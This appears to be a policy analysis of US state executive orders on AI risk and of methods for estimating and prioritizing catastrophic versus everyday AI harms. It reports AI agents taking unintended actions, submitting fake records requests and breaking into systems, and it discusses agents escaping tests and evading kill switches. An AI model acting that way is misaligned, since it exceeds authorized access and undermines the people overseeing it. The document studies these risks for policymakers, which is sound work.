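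Oregon's chief information officer has 90 days, until December 22, 2026, to send Governor Kotek a proposal for carrying out the order, according to Whole Community News' *Oregon executive order advances AI safety, oversight* (2026), which carries the governor's announcement. The order stays in force until the governor ends it, and she must reassess every three months whether it is still necessary. Few of the other orders on AI are reviewed that often. Frequent review makes sense for a technology that changes this fast, though reconsidering whether the order is needed is different from measuring the risk again.

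The effect of a purchasing rule depends on how much companies want Oregon's business. A company that earned $5 million a year from the state would be unlikely to spend $50 million redesigning a model to keep the contract. It would have more reason to do so if several states adopted the same criteria, because more of its revenue would depend on meeting them.

Whether a switch is viable also depends on which kind Oregon has in mind. One kind lets a customer cut its own connection. If an AI system that handled unemployment claims began to alter records, the state could cancel the system's access that afternoon, and the model would keep running for everyone else. This kind is fairly easy to arrange and test. A switch that stops the model everywhere is much harder, and only the developer and its hosting companies could operate it. A finding that the first kind is viable would not show whether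 the second is.

Kotek called AI an "existential and evolving risk" and described her order as a stopgap until Congress and the Oregon legislature pass comprehensive standards. The order would do little to reduce an existential risk, because a model that Oregon refused to buy could still cause a catastrophe. It would do more to protect the state's own records and services.

### Virginia's task force

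Spanberger's Order 22 covers both AI risk and data centers. Beyer (2026) reported on September 18, in *Spanberger issues executive order to hold data centers ‘accountable’*, that the order followed a long budget dispute over tax exemptions and does not impose a moratorium on development. It sets five requirements for data centers, covering openness with communities, the environment, energy prices, clean power and jobs. State agencies may no longer sign new nondisclosure agreements that hide important facts about proposed data centers, according to All Virginia News' *Spanberger’s EO 22 Rewrites Virginia’s Data-Center Rules Without Declaring a Moratorium* (2026).

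On AI, the order creates a rapid-response task force, supported by an AI Policy Planning Unit. Spanberger's reasons for creating the task force include biological weapons and escaped models, but also lost jobs and companies' use of health information and children's data without permission. The task force therefore has to deal with both tail risks and everyday harms, which avoids the gap in California's 2023 order, where the two went to different agencies. But a small unit with so many subjects may spend its time on whichever one is in the news.

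According to All Virginia News, Virginia hosts roughly a third of the world's data centers. If a government ever had to shut down a frontier model, some of the computers running it might well be there. This possibility connects the two halves of the order, but none of the five requirements concerns what a data center's operator should do during the shutdown.

In October Spanberger followed up with Executive Directive 6. Anthropic had disclosed that some of its AI agents had taken unintended actions on government websites, and some had submitted fake public-records requests to Virginia's Department of Education. As far as the state knew, the agents had not reached any sensitive information. According to the Governor of Virginia's *October Releases* (2026), the directive orders a statewide plan to prevent and respond to cyberattacks. The task force and the public safety secretary must hold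 regular briefings with AI companies, researchers and regulators to identify threats and evaluate risks. Virginia will also work with universities and other states to assess the risks of recursive self-improvement. Potomac Local News' *Virginia orders plans to address artificial intelligence cyber threats* (2026) adds that Spanberger ordered an independent review of weaknesses in the state's data systems.

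Virginia at first assumed the danger existed. Five weeks later, it ordered something much closer to an ordinary risk assessment that would examine threats and vulnerabilities.

### The three orders side by side

| | California N-9-26 | Oregon 26-26 | Virginia 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | Four possible changes to AI safety law | Third-party review and a kill-switch requirement | A response to AI risks in general |
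| Who does the work | Government Operations Agency, with Cal OES and outside experts | Chief information officer | Task force and planning unit |
| Deadline | November 16, 2026 | December 22, 2026, with a review of the order every three months | 120 days for a data center guide; regular AI briefings under the October directive |
| Breadth | AI safety and security | Frontier models in state government | AI safety, jobs, privacy, children's data and data centers |
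| Publication | Recommendations released November 18 | Proposal goes to the governor | Data center guide will be public |

California asked the most precise questions and had public answers within two months. Illinois Governor JB Pritzker's AI Cabinet, formed the same week, must assess both risks and safeguards, which places it between California and Virginia.

### Judging a safeguard without estimating the risk

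Newsom told his agency to judge whether safeguards would work without first asking how likely the danger was. There is a good case for this. Engineers certify that a fire door will hold back flames for an hour without knowing the chance of a fire in any particular building. A developer could test a kill switch in a similar way. It could run an agent in a sealed copy of its network, instruct it to avoid being stopped, and count how often the switch worked in 100 attempts. That count would be evidence, whereas an estimate of the yearly chance of an escape might be little better than a guess. The federal agencies that assessed infrastructure in 2024 mostly failed to estimate likelihood, and officials who insisted on such estimates first might wait years to adopt a useful precaution.

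The comparison is flawed because fire doors are tested against a standard fire, and nobody has defined a standard escape for AI agents. Suppose a shutdown switch stops 95% of agents that are still on their developer's servers but only 5% of those that have copied themselves elsewhere. The switch works 86% of the time if nine in ten escapes are of the first kind, but 14% of the time if only one in ten is. Its effectiveness therefore depends on how common each kind of escape is, which is a question about risk.

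On-site verifiers cost money and give more people access to a company's secrets, so a state might not want them everywhere. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026) argues that outside scrutiny of AI models should increase with risk, but officials can't follow that advice without some idea of which models are riskier.

Officials can avoid part of this problem by asking how likely the danger would have to be for a safeguard to be worth its cost. Suppose verifiers cost $50 million a year and would prevent half of all incidents that cause $10 billion in damage. They would save $5 billion multiplied by the yearly chance of such an incident, so they pay for themselves if that chance is above 1%. An official who believes the chance is between 2% and 20% can support them without a more precise estimate, but one who thinks it could be between 0.1% and 10% still needs one.

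An agency can judge whether a safeguard works against a particular event without knowing how likely the event is. To judge how much protection the safeguard gives overall, it needs at least a rough idea of which events are more common. To decide whether that protection justifies a heavy burden, it also needs to know roughly how likely the events are. Newsom's approach is therefore most convincing for measures that impose little burden, such as shutdown drills and wider incident reports, and least convincing for a cap on recursive self-improvement, which could prevent a great deal of research. Incident reports would also supply some of the missing evidence. If developers had to report every escape and where the agent had been running, the state could start to replace the invented proportions above with real ones.

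## Estimating the likelihood of an event without precedent

No agency has a record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate their frequency, which is one reason the federal sector assessments of 2024 mostly lacked probabilities. Officials can still estimate the likelihood by breaking the event into steps they know something about or by asking people with relevant knowledge. Tests of AI models, near misses and emergency exercises can improve some of these estimates. They will still be less reliable than estimates of flood risk, but some decisions don't require a probability.

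### Breaking a pathway into steps

An analyst begins with a description of how the catastrophe would happen, divided into steps that must all occur. The analyst then estimates the chance of each step, assuming that the earlier ones have occurred, and multiplies the results:

P(catastrophe) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) × …

For an AI-assisted attack on a power grid, the calculation might look like this, with invented figures:

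| Step | Estimate | If the truth is three times lower | If the truth is three times higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone attempts an attack this year | 0.2 | 0.067 | 0.6 |
| AI gives the attackers decisive help | 0.1 | 0.033 | 0.3 |
| The attackers breach the control systems | 0.05 | 0.017 | 0.15 |
| The damage spreads and causes mass casualties | 0.1 | 0.033 | 0.3 |
| All four in one year | 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 800,000 | About 1 in 120 |

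If the estimate at each of the four steps is off by a factor of three in the same direction, the answer is off by a factor of 81. British officials score the likelihood of an attack over two years, and over that period the range in the bottom row would cover scores from 1 to 3.

Errors in different directions partly cancel. If the analyst is 90% sure that each figure is within a factor of three of the true value, and the errors are unrelated, the answer has roughly a 90% chance of being within a factor of nine. That narrows the range to between 1 in 90,000 and 1 in 1,100. But one person often makes all four estimates, and someone who overrates attackers will tend to do so at every step.

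A more serious mistake is to multiply the average chances of each step as if the steps were independent. Suppose one attacker in ten is a well-funded team that breaches the grid half the time, while the rest never get in. The average chance of a breach is 0.05. Suppose also that the team could turn a breach into mass casualties 55% of the time and the others only 5% of the time, for an average of 0.1. Both averages match the table, but only the team breaches the grid, so the chance that a breach leads to mass casualties is 0.55. Using that figure raises the overall estimate from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 1,800.

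Dependence between factors can also lower the estimate. The best-funded attackers need AI least, so its help may matter least in the attacks most likely to succeed.

*Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) reviews methods from other safety-critical industries. It warns that simple trees of events may be too simplistic for AI, because technical, economic and political events affect one another. One method it recommends trying is cross-impact analysis, in which experts also judge how the contributing events are correlated. The number of pairs to consider grows quickly, from six for the four steps above to 45 for ten steps.

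The product also covers only the pathway that the analyst described. The total chance of a disaster includes every other pathway too, and *Dark Speculation* (2025) argues that nobody can list all the relevant events for frontier AI. It proposes constructing harmful scenarios systematically, which would lengthen the list but couldn't show that it was complete.

### From test scores to probabilities

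The most detailed attempt at this kind of calculation concerns cyberattacks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of attack, from amateur phishing to state espionage. Two involve sabotage of critical infrastructure, one at a small facility and the other at a large one. For each kind, the paper multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker each year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from each success. It splits the chance of success into stages, such as getting into a network and then moving through it, and estimates the chance of success at each stage assuming the previous one succeeded.

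The researchers first estimated figures for a world without useful AI, relying on past attacks and expert review. They then adjusted for AI using two hacking tests, Cybench (40 security puzzles) and BountyBench (40 real software flaws). Estimators considered the hardest task an AI model could solve and judged how much it would help at each stage of an attack. In seven of the nine risk models, expected damage was higher with the best AI of October 2025 than without AI.

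Converting a test score into a probability still requires judgment. For one ransomware risk model, nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts the researchers approached made these judgments. For the other eight risk models, including both infrastructure models, the researchers used a language model to simulate five different experts, and one human expert checked the results for implausible figures. In the ransomware model, which has both kinds of estimate, the increase in risk estimated by the human experts was in places more than ten times as large as the language model's estimate.

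The tests also leave out skills that many attacks need, such as deceiving employees. Attackers rarely publish their failures, so even the estimates for attacks without AI are unreliable. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They published the numbers so that experts could find the step they disagree on, which is probably the best reason to do such a calculation. Two officials whose estimates for the grid differ by a factor of 20 may find that they disagree only about the chance of a breach, and they can commission a test of that.

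### Near misses and exercises

Counting near misses does little on its own to make up for the lack of a record of disasters. Suppose AI agents break out of their test environments 30 times in a year and kill nobody. By the usual 95% standard, the chance that any one break-out turns deadly could still be as high as about 1 in 10, which would mean about three deadly events a year. That yearly limit would be the same if nobody had counted the break-outs and we knew only that the year had passed without deaths.

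The reports become useful when they describe how far each incident went. If the agents reached industrial control systems in 6 of the 30 cases, an analyst can estimate the probability of that step in a pathway at 0.2. This estimate may be biased, because companies notice only some break-outs and SB 53 doesn't require them to report most of those. An agent that breaks out of a test on its own may also behave differently from one that a criminal is directing.

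A tabletop exercise provides evidence about the later steps. Participants talk through an invented emergency and decide what they would do as the organizers reveal new information. The output is a list of delays, misunderstandings and missing powers. For instance, grid operators might discover that nobody is sure who can order a substation offline. RAND's *Looking Beyond the Government’s Regulatory Toolkit* combined observations from five such exercises with interviews and a literature review to identify what businesses and civil society could do about AI risks. It used the exercises to study responses, not to estimate how likely an emergency was.

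Exercises are a poor source of probabilities because the organizers decide that the emergency happens. A few exercises also provide little information about how often the response would fail. If operators reacted too slowly in three exercises out of five, the true failure rate could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. Players also know that nobody will be hurt if they choose badly, so they may act differently in a real emergency.

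### Asking experts

Officials who lack data can ask experts, often using the Delphi method. Experts answer separately and anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. The anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a famous colleague. The method produces a range of opinions with reasons, but it fails when the experts share a blind spot, because agreement among them is not evidence of accuracy.

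*Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) reports a Delphi study that RAND ran online in January and February 2025. Over three rounds, 24 US-based experts in AI technology and policy assessed whether each of 11 categories of legal and policy measures would give developers reasons to make a catastrophe less likely, and how desirable and feasible each was.

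The experts rated most categories as uncertain on both desirability and feasibility, and by the last round they had become more skeptical about feasibility. The two most promising categories were incentives to find and disclose risks, and voluntary safety standards. Mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on particular actors were among the least promising. The experts also thought comprehensive federal measures were unlikely within five to ten years.

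The study shows which policies a small group of American specialists thought worth pursuing, but it contains no probability of a catastrophe, so it could not fill in any row of the grid table. A low rating is also ambiguous, because the experts might have rated a measure badly for being politically hopeless even if it would work. Trump revoked Biden's AI order in the same weeks, which may have affected their views on feasibility. Less than two years later, California's advisers recommended independent testing by state-licensed verifiers, which is close to the mandatory audits that the RAND panel had rated poorly.

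Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked experts for probabilities. Between September and November 2025, 272 experts from 37 countries rated only the risks they knew about from a list of 24 kinds of AI risk. For each risk they rated, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm. The top level, "catastrophic", meant more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or an intangible harm on a similar scale, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide.

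The average estimated probability of a catastrophe by 2030 without new precautions was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. For weapons and cyberattacks, it was 21%, or 12% if governments and companies took cost-effective precautions.

A few alarmed experts can greatly raise an average estimate. If nine people answer 1% and a tenth answers 91%, the average is 10%, although nine consider the event very unlikely. Saeri and colleagues found that their experts disagreed most about how likely catastrophe is, and acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their peers.

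The separate figures do not give an overall risk either. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. If all 18 depended on the same event, that chance would be 10%. The researchers did not ask about the combined chance, and they warn against inferring from their results that it is high.

### How far forecasters disagree

Forecasting panels put precisely worded questions to the same people over several years, so that researchers can eventually score some of the answers. The newest figures are in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), on a survey from May and June 2026. One question was about a catastrophe, directly caused by AI, in which more than 10% of the world's population dies within five years. The median expert's answer depended heavily on how fast AI advances by 2030:

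| AI progress | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The institute's summary has no matching figure for superforecasters. The best direct comparison is still the institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which used the same 10% threshold. The median AI expert in the tournament put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 12%, and the median superforecaster put it at about 2%. The figures for 2030 were 0.35% and 0.01%.

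Experts and superforecasters nearly agree about the likelihood of smaller disasters. In the 2026 survey, the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. Superforecasters gave 70%, and the public gave 35%. These are the closest available estimates for the kind of event that SB 53 covers, since the death thresholds are almost the same. The match is only approximate, because the forecasters most often expected such events to come from cyberattacks and from AI errors in critical infrastructure, and SB 53 probably excludes most plain errors.

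The two expert surveys are hard to reconcile. In the institute's survey, experts gave at most a one-in-four chance of the smaller event by 2031 from all AI causes. The experts whom Saeri and colleagues surveyed gave almost as high a chance, by 2030, to a catastrophe with a death threshold 20,000 times higher, from weapons and cyberattacks alone. That survey's definition of catastrophe included intangible harms, which may explain part of the difference. An agency that consulted only one of these panels would overestimate how settled the matter is.

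The widest published gap between estimates comes from people whom researchers chose because they disagreed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a two-month debate in 2023 between 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the skeptics put it at 0.12%. That gap is not typical of experts in general, but *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) also found large disagreements across its questions among the institute's regular panel of 339 experts. Disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the total variation in forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the other half.

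Past accuracy has not settled whether to trust superforecasters or experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scored the 38 questions from the 2022 tournament that had come due. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts had given it 8.6%. Across all 38 questions, though, the two groups were about equally accurate, and the more accurate forecasters were no more or less worried about the long run than the less accurate ones. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's, which is a good reason to ask a panel rather than one adviser.

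### What a single figure hides

Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, argues that a probability is often the wrong thing to ask for, because it mixes randomness with ignorance. In his example, you have seen only three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. Going by those three sides, the probability of rolling a star is 1/3. But you know of only one star among the six sides, so what Lohn calls the "belief" in a star is 1/6. Up to four sides could have a star, so its "plausibility" is 4/6. The gap between belief and plausibility measures how much you don't know.

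The same distinction could explain some of the disagreement about AI. In Lohn's arithmetic, probability is the evidence for an event divided by the total evidence for and against it. Suppose two people both put the evidence for a catastrophe at 0.05%. One puts the evidence against it at 49.95% and treats the rest as unknown, which gives a probability of 0.1%. The other puts the evidence against it at only 0.15%, which gives 25%. They agree on the evidence for a catastrophe but disagree about how much anyone knows. Lohn therefore recommends that officials who ask for a probability also ask how strong the evidence is on each side.

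The questions are easy to ask, but the results calculated from the answers depend heavily on how the rest of each answer is interpreted. If two independent experts are 15% and 20% confident that a catastrophe will happen, their combined belief is 32% if the rest of each answer represents ignorance, but only 3% or 4% if it represents confidence that no catastrophe will happen. Lohn accepts that both approaches are attempts to "quantify the unknowable".

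Some critics would keep such numbers out of policy. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay on normaltech.ai, argues that human extinction is too unlike any past event for records to justify a probability, and that no adequate theory exists from which to deduce one. *A case for nuanced risk assessment* defends stated probabilities because they are clearer than words like "unlikely" and make forecasters accountable. The point about clarity seems right, but the one about accountability is weaker here because the 2022 tournament found no link between forecasters' short-run accuracy and their views on long-run risk.

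### Deciding without a probability

An agency can sometimes avoid the problem by comparing its options across several possible futures. The Federation of American Scientists recommends policies that hold up whichever way AI develops, and describes three broad views of where it is going. AI may prove overhyped, it may spread gradually as electricity did, or it may become autonomous and hard to control. A state deciding how to protect its grid might estimate the net benefit of each option in each future, in millions of dollars (all invented):

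| Option | AI disappoints | AI spreads gradually | AI becomes autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Manual backup controls | 5 | 15 | 30 |
| AI-run intrusion monitoring | −5 | 40 | 10 |
| Ban on AI in control rooms | −10 | −20 | 60 |

Manual controls are better than doing nothing in every column, so the state can justify them without estimating how likely each future is. Protections that also help against storms and ordinary faults can often be justified the same way.

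Choosing between manual controls and monitoring is harder, because monitoring is better only if AI spreads gradually. If the state could rule out the first column, monitoring would be better on average only when the chance of gradual spread was above about 44%. As with the cost of on-site verifiers, a rough estimate is enough if it is clearly above or below that figure.

Officials can compare options without probabilities by choosing the one with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is the difference between an option's result and the best result available in the same future. The largest regret is $30 million for manual controls, $50 million for monitoring and $60 million for the ban, so they would choose manual controls. But if they dismiss autonomous AI as science fiction and delete the last column, the largest regret becomes $25 million for manual controls and $10 million for monitoring,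 and they would choose monitoring. Deleting a future has the same effect as giving it a probability of zero, so the choice of scenarios can reintroduce the judgments about probability that this method was supposed to avoid.

This approach cannot settle whether to impose the ban, which is the best option in one future and the worst in the other two. Someone still has to judge how likely that future is, or at least how much the state should pay to insure against it. The Federation of American Scientists suggests asking what evidence would change that judgment and whether it would arrive in time to act. If operators could switch off AI in their control rooms within weeks, and warning signs were likely to appear months ahead, the state could reasonably wait before imposing a ban. It would have less reason to delay training people to run the grid by hand, because they could not learn that in a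 few weeks.

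## Choosing between everyday harms and extreme events

An agency with money for one study has to choose its scope before anyone has estimated the risks. Suppose a state can study either AI-enabled fraud, which costs its residents $400 million a year, or an AI catastrophe that would cost $1 trillion (the figures here are invented). The catastrophe has the higher expected cost if its chance of happening each year is above 1 in 2,500. At 1 in 10,000, its expected annual cost is $100 million, a quarter of the cost of fraud. At 1 in 120, it is about $8.3 billion, roughly 20 times the cost of fraud.

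Both probabilities come from the hypothetical grid attack in the previous section, where modest errors at each step were enough to produce the difference between them. Two careful analysts could therefore rank the risks in opposite orders.

The ranking depends just as much on the size of the disaster. The Federation of American Scientists offers two precedents for something that copies itself beyond human control: the NotPetya malware, which cost more than $10 billion, and COVID-19, which cost more than $10 trillion. To match $400 million of fraud a year, a $10 billion event would have to happen every 25 years, but a $10 trillion event only every 25,000 years.

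### The case for extreme events

Some people would study extreme events first because they think one enormous loss can outweigh many ordinary ones. According to the Federation of American Scientists, people who expect AI to become autonomous may treat catastrophic risk as a top priority even if the chance of extinction is low or very uncertain.

But this reasoning would have an agency study any disaster that someone imagines to be large enough. A $1,000 trillion loss would outrank the fraud at odds of 1 in 2.5 million a year, a chance nobody can distinguish from zero. The argument is good only with independent evidence of a route to the disaster, such as a test in which a model completes one of the harder steps.

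Another premise is that some losses are irreversible. Officials who misjudge fraud this year can correct the mistake next year, but they may not get another chance after a large enough catastrophe. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) points out that people can predict that a nuclear weapon would cause great harm without watching one explode. It also describes the Morris worm of 1988, a student's program that compromised 5–10% of all internet-connected machines within a day. Researchers had warned about weak computer security for more than a decade, but by the time the internet became a commercial network, its early design flaws were very hard to remove.

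Precautions can be hard to reverse too. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that acting too early can entrench measures that don't work. Many everyday harms are also permanent for the person who suffers them, such as a patient's death after an insurer's software wrongly refuses treatment. These objections count against hasty regulation much more than against hasty study, because an agency can abandon a study that finds nothing. Irreversibility is therefore a better reason to assess extreme events early than to regulate them early.

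The last premise is that markets and courts already deal with common harms. Fraud victims complain, banks refund them and prosecutors bring charges. But if a company worth $100 billion caused $1 trillion of damage, its owners would lose at most a tenth of that amount, so the fear of lawsuits would give them too little reason to be careful.

Liability works badly for catastrophes, and it often works badly for common harms too. Someone who loses $300 to a voice-cloning scam will rarely sue. Courts do respond to common harms, but sometimes decades late. In the tobacco case that Bommasani and colleagues describe, researchers had strong evidence linking smoking to lung cancer in the 1950s, but the main settlement with the states came in 1998.

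### The case for everyday harms

Governments have an obvious reason to start with everyday harms, which are already happening and can be counted, though the counts so far are poor. Bengio and colleagues found that scams, blackmail and fake intimate images made with AI are well documented, but that systematic data on how common and severe they are remains limited. The $400 million fraud figure in the example might be $200 million or $1 billion. That range is still far narrower than the one for the grid estimate, which spanned a factor of more than 6,000, and a survey of fraud victims could narrow it within a year.

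The evidence available to officials changes quickly, though. In June 2025, Bommasani and colleagues followed the first International AI Safety Report in listing AI-enabled hacking among the risks with unclear but growing evidence. Eight months later, Bengio and colleagues described the evidence on cybersecurity vulnerabilities as robust. An agency that assessed only established harms in mid-2025 would have left out hacking, and a year later AI agents broke into real companies.

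Agencies also have more authority and skill to deal with everyday harms. A consumer protection office already knows how to investigate a lender, and Bommasani and colleagues note that existing regulators could address many AI harms without new AI-specific powers. But an office that already collects complaints and audits lenders may learn less from another study than an agency that has never looked at AI and biological weapons. Agencies can also gain skills they lack. The Federation of American Scientists, for example, proposes a reserve of AI experts with security clearances whom the government could call up in a crisis, but an agency that studies only what it already understands has no reason to hire such experts.

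Critics object most that speculative threats draw attention away from present victims. Those who think AI is overhyped fear that governments will worry about the distant future and neglect fraud, bias, poor purchasing decisions and systems that fail.

The claim that attention to extreme events displaces work on everyday harms is difficult to test, because nobody keeps a list of the studies that officials decided not to order. California's record in September 2024 counts somewhat against it. Governor Newsom signed 17 bills on generative AI in 30 days, by his office's count. Most dealt with everyday matters such as election deepfakes, sexually explicit images, performers' likenesses and insurers' use of AI to review treatment. He vetoed SB 1047, the main bill on catastrophes. Legislators had passed bills on both subjects. Displacement is more plausible inside a single agency, where the one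 person who knows how to test a model can't work on two projects at once.

### Studying both together

A joint study of everyday harms and extreme events makes sense if the same weakness can cause both. Suppose banks give AI agents access to more accounts than they need. A thief could trick an agent into making small transfers, and a hostile government could use the same access to freeze payments across the country.

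Suppose tighter access rules would cost $45 million a year and reduce both risks in the opening example by 10%. They would prevent $40 million of fraud and, if the probability of the catastrophe is 1 in 10,000, another $10 million in expected losses. A team studying only fraud or only the catastrophe would reject the rules because the savings it counted would be less than the cost. But the combined savings are $50 million, so the rules are worth having.

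An assessment with a wide scope can also catch a disaster that arrives slowly. One example is what the Federation of American Scientists calls gradual disempowerment, in which people hand decisions to AI systems bit by bit until they have little influence over how society runs. No single day would look like a catastrophe, and the first signs would probably be ordinary, such as benefits officers approving whatever the software recommends. *Managing Extreme AI Risks Amid Rapid Progress* (2024), a paper in *Science*, likewise lists large-scale social harms alongside malicious use and irreversible loss of control.

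The overlap has limits. A biased hiring system and a tool for designing pathogens share no obvious remedy, and a study of both would need two sets of experts. Very wide studies may also be shallow. The United Nations' scientific panel on AI organized its July 2026 preliminary report into seven domains, ranging from economics and security to culture and child safety, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). A more manageable rule for a state agency would be to study two risks together when one precaution could reduce both. The agency could study the rest separately but report the results in the same units. California's 2023 order did not require this for its separate studies of benefits and blackouts.

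### Newsom's veto of SB 1047

California Governor Gavin Newsom had to take a position on scope when he decided whether to sign SB 1047, an AI safety bill. It would have required developers of advanced models to write protocols for preventing catastrophes and submit safety plans to the attorney general, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

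In his veto message of September 29, 2024, Newsom (2024) agreed with the bill's author that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" and rejected the view that California should leave the national security risks of AI to the federal government. He was therefore not arguing that the state should ignore extreme events.

One of his objections was that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that smaller, specialized models might turn out to be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public a false sense of security. That is a reason to cover more models, not to study everyday harms instead.

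He also objected that the bill took no account of whether a system operated in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. This objection does favor everyday harms, since those tests would cover software that screens benefit claims as readily as software that runs a power plant. They would be less useful for an unreleased model. The AI agents that broke into outside systems in the summer of 2026 were still in testing or development, so a rule about deployment might not have covered them.

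His third objection concerned evidence. He wanted rules based on an "empirical trajectory analysis", meaning a study of where AI systems and their capabilities are heading. He had also said the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and the two positions are consistent only if tests and trends count as evidence. As an example of scientific work already under way, he cited the infrastructure analyses he had ordered in 2023, but these were secret, so most legislators could not have used them to write a better bill.

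Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which had co-sponsored the bill, argued in a California State Senate press release that the veto was a dangerous gamble because catastrophic threats might appear quickly. Newsom signed a narrower law, SB 53, exactly a year later. No AI catastrophe happened in between, but a single year is weak evidence that the delay was safe.

### Two expert reports on acting early

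On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that three academic leaders, Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, would help the state develop rules for AI. Their working group published the California Report in June 2025. It took no position on any particular bill, but it said officials could use simulations, adversarial tests and comparisons with earlier technologies as evidence, not only harms that have already happened.

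One of the report's comparisons is with the oil industry, where ExxonMobil's researchers modeled future global warming with 63–83% accuracy while the company publicly emphasized how uncertain the science was. The example shows that a prediction can be good enough to act on. It is weaker support for studying rare catastrophes, because warming, like lung cancer from smoking, is a gradual harm on which data accumulated for decades. The report's examples are also warnings that proved right, and judging how far to trust early warnings in general would require including some that proved wrong.

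Bommasani and colleagues recommend that officials focus on marginal risk, the risk that AI adds to what society already faces from older technologies such as search engines. This can change the ranking again. If thieves would have stolen $300 million of the $400 million anyway, through ordinary phone calls and emails, AI adds only $100 million. That equals the expected cost of the catastrophe at a probability of 1 in 10,000, assuming AI accounts for all of that risk. But people can also attack a power grid without AI, so analysts have to subtract that existing risk from the catastrophe estimate too.

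The second edition of the International AI Safety Report, from February 2026, explains its scope more explicitly. Bengio and colleagues narrowed it to "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impact, which the first edition had covered. They kept fraud and job losses, so "emerging risks" includes more than catastrophic ones.

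They gave two reasons: careful analysis is most valuable where uncertainty is greatest, and the UN panel was going to cover the broader effects. The first is probably the best argument for studying extreme events, because it holds even if the danger turns out to be small. A study is worth paying for if it can reduce the uncertainty and could change a decision. Testing whether a model can break into a copy of a water company's network would reduce the uncertainty, while another essay on superintelligence might not.

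Both groups of experts also discuss the dilemma between acting too early and waiting too long, which came up in the debate over SB 53. According to Xinhua, the UN panel, which Bengio co-chairs, warned more bluntly in July 2026 that by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late to act. That is a reason to gather evidence sooner, but an agency can't use it to decide which of two early studies to fund.

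### Three expectations about AI

People who disagree about scope often disagree about what kind of technology AI is. The Federation of American Scientists' three views of AI's path, which the previous section used as possible futures, also differ on who causes the harm, which history is relevant and what deserves attention first.

| View | Who causes the harm | Historical comparison | Main concerns |
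|---|---|---|---|
| Mirage: AI is overhyped | People who sell, fund and deploy it | Cryptocurrencies, earlier AI booms | Fraud, wasted investment, systems that don't work |
| Normal technology: AI spreads over decades | People and institutions using AI | Steam power, electricity | Unreliable systems in critical jobs, misplaced trust, dangerous skills in more hands |
| Autonomous power: AI may act for itself | Increasingly, AI systems themselves | Biological evolution, pandemics | Loss of control, concentration of power |

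Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the second view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They don't dismiss catastrophic risks, but they would deal with them mainly through resilience, the ability to absorb a shock and recover from it. They argue that drastic measures based on the difficulty of controlling superintelligent AI would make things worse. In slides about the paper, Narayanan sums up the world's readiness for catastrophic risks as "we have work to do but we're on track".

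An agency that took this advice would spend less time estimating the chance of a rogue AI and more time finding out, for example, how quickly a hospital could restore its records after an attack. Backups, like manual controls for a power grid, are worth having however likely a rogue AI is. According to a review on the legal site Jotwell, Narayanan and Kapoor are arguing against safety laws they consider too aggressive, with SB 1047 as their example, and their argument doesn't extend to laws on present harms such as deepfakes.

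Relying on resilience means betting that society can recover from the damage. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, also disputes the inference that AI is continuous with past technologies because its effects will arrive gradually. The reply accepts that the policy conclusions may still be right.

The incidents of 2026 have not settled the matter. AI agents broke into systems nobody had told them to enter, which is closer to what the third view predicts. But the British government judged that existing security measures would almost certainly have stopped them, which fits the second view.

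The Federation of American Scientists suggests that people with different views could still agree on better measurement, more transparency about models, and government staff who can check developers' claims. Its study relies mostly on the second and third views and uses worst cases as stress tests, without trying to settle how plausible they are. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that has published a statement on superintelligence, paid for the study. The funding may have influenced the choice of subject, though only the funding itself can be documented, and the federation states that the views are the authors' own.

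### What else decides an agency's scope

Official assessments raise the same problem. An agency's mission, legal powers, secrecy rules, budget and recent news can all affect what it studies, and the public record is usually weaker evidence than it seems.

| Factor | Documented | Plausible, but an inference |
|---|---|---|
| Mission | The California Report's authors focused on frontier models because they understood Newsom to have asked for that | Cal OES, an emergency agency, tends to look for sudden disasters |
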